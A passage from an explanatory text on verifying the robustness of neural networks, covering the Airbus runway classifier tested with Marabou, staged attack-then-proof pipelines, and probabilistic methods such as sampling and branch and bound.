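Airbus recorded video on 400 flights for a project on automatic taxiing, take-off and landing. *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing* (Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2024) examines a prototype network trained on images from the taxiing videos. The network classifies greyscale images of 32 × 32 pixels as showing an aircraft, a vehicle, a person or none of these. It has about 8,000 ReLUs and classifies 1,145 of 1,342 test images correctly. Airbus does not plan to use this version in its products.

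The study covered three kinds of change to an image, with pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1:

- **Noise of ε:** each pixel may change independently by up to ε.
- **Brightness of β:** all pixels change by the same amount, up to β.
- **Contrast of γ:** one factor between 1 − γ and 1 + γ multiplies every pixel's distance from a fixed average of 0.2585.

The researchers used Marabou, which accepts a range for each input but has no built-in way to represent brightness changes. They therefore put an extra layer in front of the network, which takes one new input and adds it to every pixel. If the original pixels stay fixed, only this new input varies, compared with 1,024 inputs for noise. If the pixels may vary too, the check covers brightness and noise together. Marabou cannot multiply two varying quantities, so contrast needs a separate network for each image, which is why the study did not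 combine it with noise.

The brightness formula lets a pixel's value rise above 1, whereas a camera would record that pixel as white, so a proof about brightness doesn't cover overexposed photographs.

### How one answer settles others

For each image, Elboher and colleagues wanted answers for five noise levels, from 0 to 0.2, and six brightness levels, from 0 to 0.5. This makes a grid of 30 combinations. Their algorithm starts with the highest noise and no change in brightness, then follows two rules:

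1. If Marabou finds a counterexample, it is also a counterexample for every wider brightness range at that noise level. The algorithm fills in those answers and moves to the next lower noise level.
2. If Marabou proves robustness, the proof also holds for all lower noise at that brightness level. The algorithm fills in those answers and moves to the next higher brightness level.

Each answer completes a row or a column, so ten questions are enough for the whole grid if none times out. Marabou attempted 13,231 questions for 1,097 images, about 12 per image. Timeouts probably explain the extra questions, because after each timeout the algorithm searches the rest of that column separately. The method still avoided 59% of the questions. Bisection avoided 62% for contrast, which had nine levels.

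The time limits were generous, at 6.25 hours per question and 80 hours per image. Another 48 images exceeded the 80-hour limit, and the results for noise and brightness exclude them.

### What the runway study found

The table shows the results for noise without any change in brightness. The last column contains the images for which Marabou gave neither a proof nor a counterexample.

| Noise | Proved robust | Counterexample | Undecided |
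|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 235 | 325 | 537 |
| 0.10 | 14 | 829 | 254 |
| 0.15 | 4 | 1,036 | 57 |

At noise of 0.20, Marabou found counterexamples for 1,087 images. The study therefore gives an upper limit on the tolerance of 99% of the images, but a lower limit above zero for only 21%, partly because the lowest noise level tested was 0.05, about 13 steps on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255. Checks at one or two steps would probably have produced lower limits above zero for many of the other 862 images. Proofs also took longer as the noise grew, averaging about 5 minutes at 0.05 and 31 minutes at 0.10. Counterexamples took less than a minute at both levels.

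The network was much more robust to changes in brightness and contrast. Marabou proved robustness for 98% of the images at a brightness change of 0.1 and for 87% at 0.5, with no undecided cases. For contrast changes, the share fell from 96% at 0.1 to 21% at 0.9. At 0.1, 24 images still had a counterexample for brightness and 42 for contrast. The network's overall tolerance is that of its least robust image, so it is below 0.1 for both.

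Elboher and colleagues conclude that the network is considerably more vulnerable to noise than to brightness or contrast changes. Noise must do at least as much damage at the same level, because noise of 0.1 allows any change that moves no pixel by more than 0.1, and this includes brightness and contrast changes of 0.1. The size of the difference is the informative part, with 829 counterexamples for noise at 0.1 and 24 for brightness.

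Tolerance to noise also depends on how much the brightness may change. At noise of 0.05, allowing brightness changes of up to 0.4 reduced the number of proofs from 235 to 69. An operator who expects both noise and brightness changes would need limits for the combination, because limits set for each separately would be too high.

Marabou has reported false proofs, as earlier sections described. Elboher and colleagues hope to use a version that produces a proof another program can check.

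### Attack first, exact search last

The runway study used the same slow verifier for every question, but another Airbus study saved time by trying faster methods first. In *Surrogate Neural Networks Local Stability for Aircraft Predictive Maintenance*, Ducoffe, Povéda and colleagues (2024) tested networks that predict 81 stresses in an aircraft structure from 216 load measurements. Such a network replaces a slow engineering simulation, and Airbus hopes to use its predictions to plan maintenance for individual aircraft.

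These networks output numbers rather than classes, so the requirement limited how much each prediction could change. If every load changed by up to 5%, every predicted stress had to stay within 5% of the original prediction, or within 1 unit for stresses of 10 or less.

Ducoffe and colleagues tested 1,000 inputs in three stages. They first ran an adversarial attack to look for violations. They then used CROWN, a fast approximate verifier, to try to prove the remaining inputs stable, and settled the rest with mixed-integer programming. The table compares a network trained for 2 passes through the data with one trained for 500.

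| Stage | 2 passes | 500 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | 442 unstable, 10.7 s | 448 unstable, 11.5 s |
| Approximate proof | 554 stable, 2.0 s | 529 stable, 1.9 s |
| Exact method | 4 stable, 3.9 s | 23 stable, 307 s |
| All three stages | 16.6 s | 320 s |
| Exact method alone | 267 s | 1,091 s |

For the second network, the exact method took 96% of the total running time but handled only 23 of the 1,000 inputs. If it had been too slow to run, the first two stages would still have settled the other 977 in about 13 seconds. The attack found every unstable input, but the researchers could know this only because the later stages proved the others stable.

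All these results are for a noise level of 5%. For the first network, 558 inputs have a tolerance of at least 5% and 442 have a lower one. Running the same three stages at 2% and 10% would narrow the bounds on the tolerance of many inputs, and the exact method would again be needed only for the few that the faster methods could not decide.

### Certified and attacked distances

Some recent papers report a proved lower limit on the tolerance and an upper limit, which is the smallest change with which an attack succeeded. *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026) does this for 100 samples in a task with rotated handwritten digits. For 18 samples, no attack succeeded within the search range, so there was no upper limit. For the other 82, the upper limit was on average 3.4 times the lower one. The true tolerance could be anywhere between the two limits, because the proof may underestimate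 it and the attack may have missed a smaller change.

Reporting both numbers also helps readers check the proof, since a certificate is wrong if an attack succeeds at a distance it covers.

A verifier can often prove a lower limit on the noise tolerance at noise levels well below the one where it begins to fail. In *FocusBranch* (2026), the noise may change a few pixels by any amount, and its size is the number of pixels changed. With a time limit of 30 minutes for most questions, the tool verified 99.8% of its test cases for three pixels, 98.8% for four and 86.6% for five. An analyst whose six-pixel query timed out could probably still get a proof for three or four.

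### The probability of an error

A counterexample at a given noise level may be a very rare noise pattern. In the Airbus images, noise can change 1,024 pixels independently. If a neuron gives all of them equally strong weights, random noise typically changes the neuron's sum by only about 2% as much as the worst pattern does, because most of the increases and decreases cancel out. In *Robustness of Neural Networks*, Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019) argue that worst-case robustness is too strict for practical networks and propose asking whether the network's answer stays the same with a high enough probability.

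That probability depends on which noise patterns are likely. The small classifier from the first section has a tolerance of 0.4 for the input (0.3, 0.4). With noise of up to 0.42, it misclassifies only the inputs in a small triangle at one corner of the square of allowed inputs. The table shows how often it errs under three assumptions about the noise.

| Assumed noise | Probability of an error |
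|---|---|
| Every point in the square is equally likely | 0.11% |
| Each feature reads 0.42 too high or 0.42 too low, with equal chances | 25% |
| Both features always read 0.42 too high | 100% |

The first assumption might suit random electrical noise. The third describes a calibration fault affecting both sensors, which can easily happen. An attacker who can choose the noise would also pick the bad corner every time.

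FANNet can calculate such probabilities with the model checker Storm, as *A Formal Approach to Identifying the Impact of Noise on Neural Networks* describes. For the leukaemia classifier, the probability of a correct answer was exactly 1 for noise of up to 11% and then fell. The article doesn't give the probability of each noise pattern, but giving every whole percentage the same probability would be the natural choice.

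Naseer marks a probability of 0.98 on a chart that covers noise of up to 20%. In the original FANNet results, 3 of 32 patients had a counterexample at 20%. If 0.98 is the average over a similar set of patients at that level, three such patients would receive the wrong diagnosis under about a fifth of the noise patterns. The average stays high because the other 29 are never misclassified.

### Estimating the probability by sampling

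Sampling is the easiest way to estimate a probability when the noise is too large for a verifier. *ε-weakened Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) uses a statistical test on random samples to assess what share of the inputs in a noise region the network classifies correctly. For example, if 2,995 independent samples contain no error, an analyst can be 95% confident that the probability of an error is below 0.1%. The same number of samples is enough for any network, any number of inputs and any amount of noise.

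The result still does not rule out a counterexample. In the first row of the table above, 100 random samples would miss the triangle 89% of the time. Experiments with attacks show the same problem. *ProCerDCL* (2026) calculates a distance within which random noise is unlikely to change a network's decision, and compares it with the distance at which an attack succeeds. In one test, noise affected nine pixels in the corner of an image of a handwritten digit. The calculated distance was below the attack's for 57% of the images in one software setting and 64% in another. For the rest, the attack succeeded at or within the distance the method had certified.

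Naseer's sampling tool, QuanDA, works through a network layer by layer. It calculates each neuron's range, divides it into five segments and draws samples from combinations of segments. From these samples it estimates how likely each neuron in the next layer is to fall in each of its own segments. She found that the hidden neurons' values were far from evenly spread even when all inputs were equally likely, which is a good reason to distrust methods that assume an even spread.

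QuanDA repeats its estimate n times and uses Hoeffding's inequality to limit the sampling error. The probability that the average differs from its expected value by t or more is at most:

*2e^(−2nt²)*

Naseer chose t = 0.05 and a confidence of 87%, which requires 547 repetitions. At 4.5 minutes each, they would take about 41 hours for one safety property on one ACAS Xu network. Current verifiers prove property 1 on any of these networks in seconds.

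As Naseer acknowledges, the inequality also applies only to individual layers and gives no limit for the final output. It measures how much the estimates vary, so it cannot reveal an error that every repetition shares. QuanDA could make such an error because it weights the segments of each neuron separately, although neurons that receive the same inputs often depend on one another. In the two-pixel example, the neurons for "too bright" and "too dark" could never both be on.

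### Proving limits on a probability

Branch and bound can replace a statistical estimate with limits that are certain for a given noise distribution. In *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2025) divide the input region into boxes and calculate limits on the network's output in each. If the output is correct throughout a box, they add the box's probability to the lower limit on the chance of a correct answer. If the output is wrong throughout a box, they subtract its probability from the upper limit. They then split the undecided boxes, starting with the most probable.

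On the small classifier, suppose the noise is 0.5 and every point in the square is equally likely. Limits on the two hidden neurons are enough for this calculation:

| Rounds of cutting undecided squares into four | Lower limit on a correct answer | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 100% |
| 2 | 93.8% | 100% |
| 3 | 95.3% | 100% |
| 4 | 96.5% | 99.2% |

The true probability is 98.2%. After four rounds, the upper limit is below 100%, which also proves that the network is not robust at this level.

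On robustness questions about ACAS Xu, Boetius and colleagues' method took 21 seconds on average, compared with 33 minutes for an earlier tool. Their method can stop at any time and still return valid limits, though these may be too wide to be useful. In the worst case, the problem is at least as hard as ordinary verification, and splitting the inputs becomes impractical for images, as it did for worst-case proofs.

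The method also needs a distribution for which a computer can calculate the probability of any box. Many common distributions qualify, and Boetius and colleagues show how to handle correlated normal distributions by adding a layer to the network. The resulting limits are guaranteed only if the chosen distribution is right. An engineer would have to estimate it from records of the sensor's errors, and the calculation would assign zero probability to any fault missing from those records.
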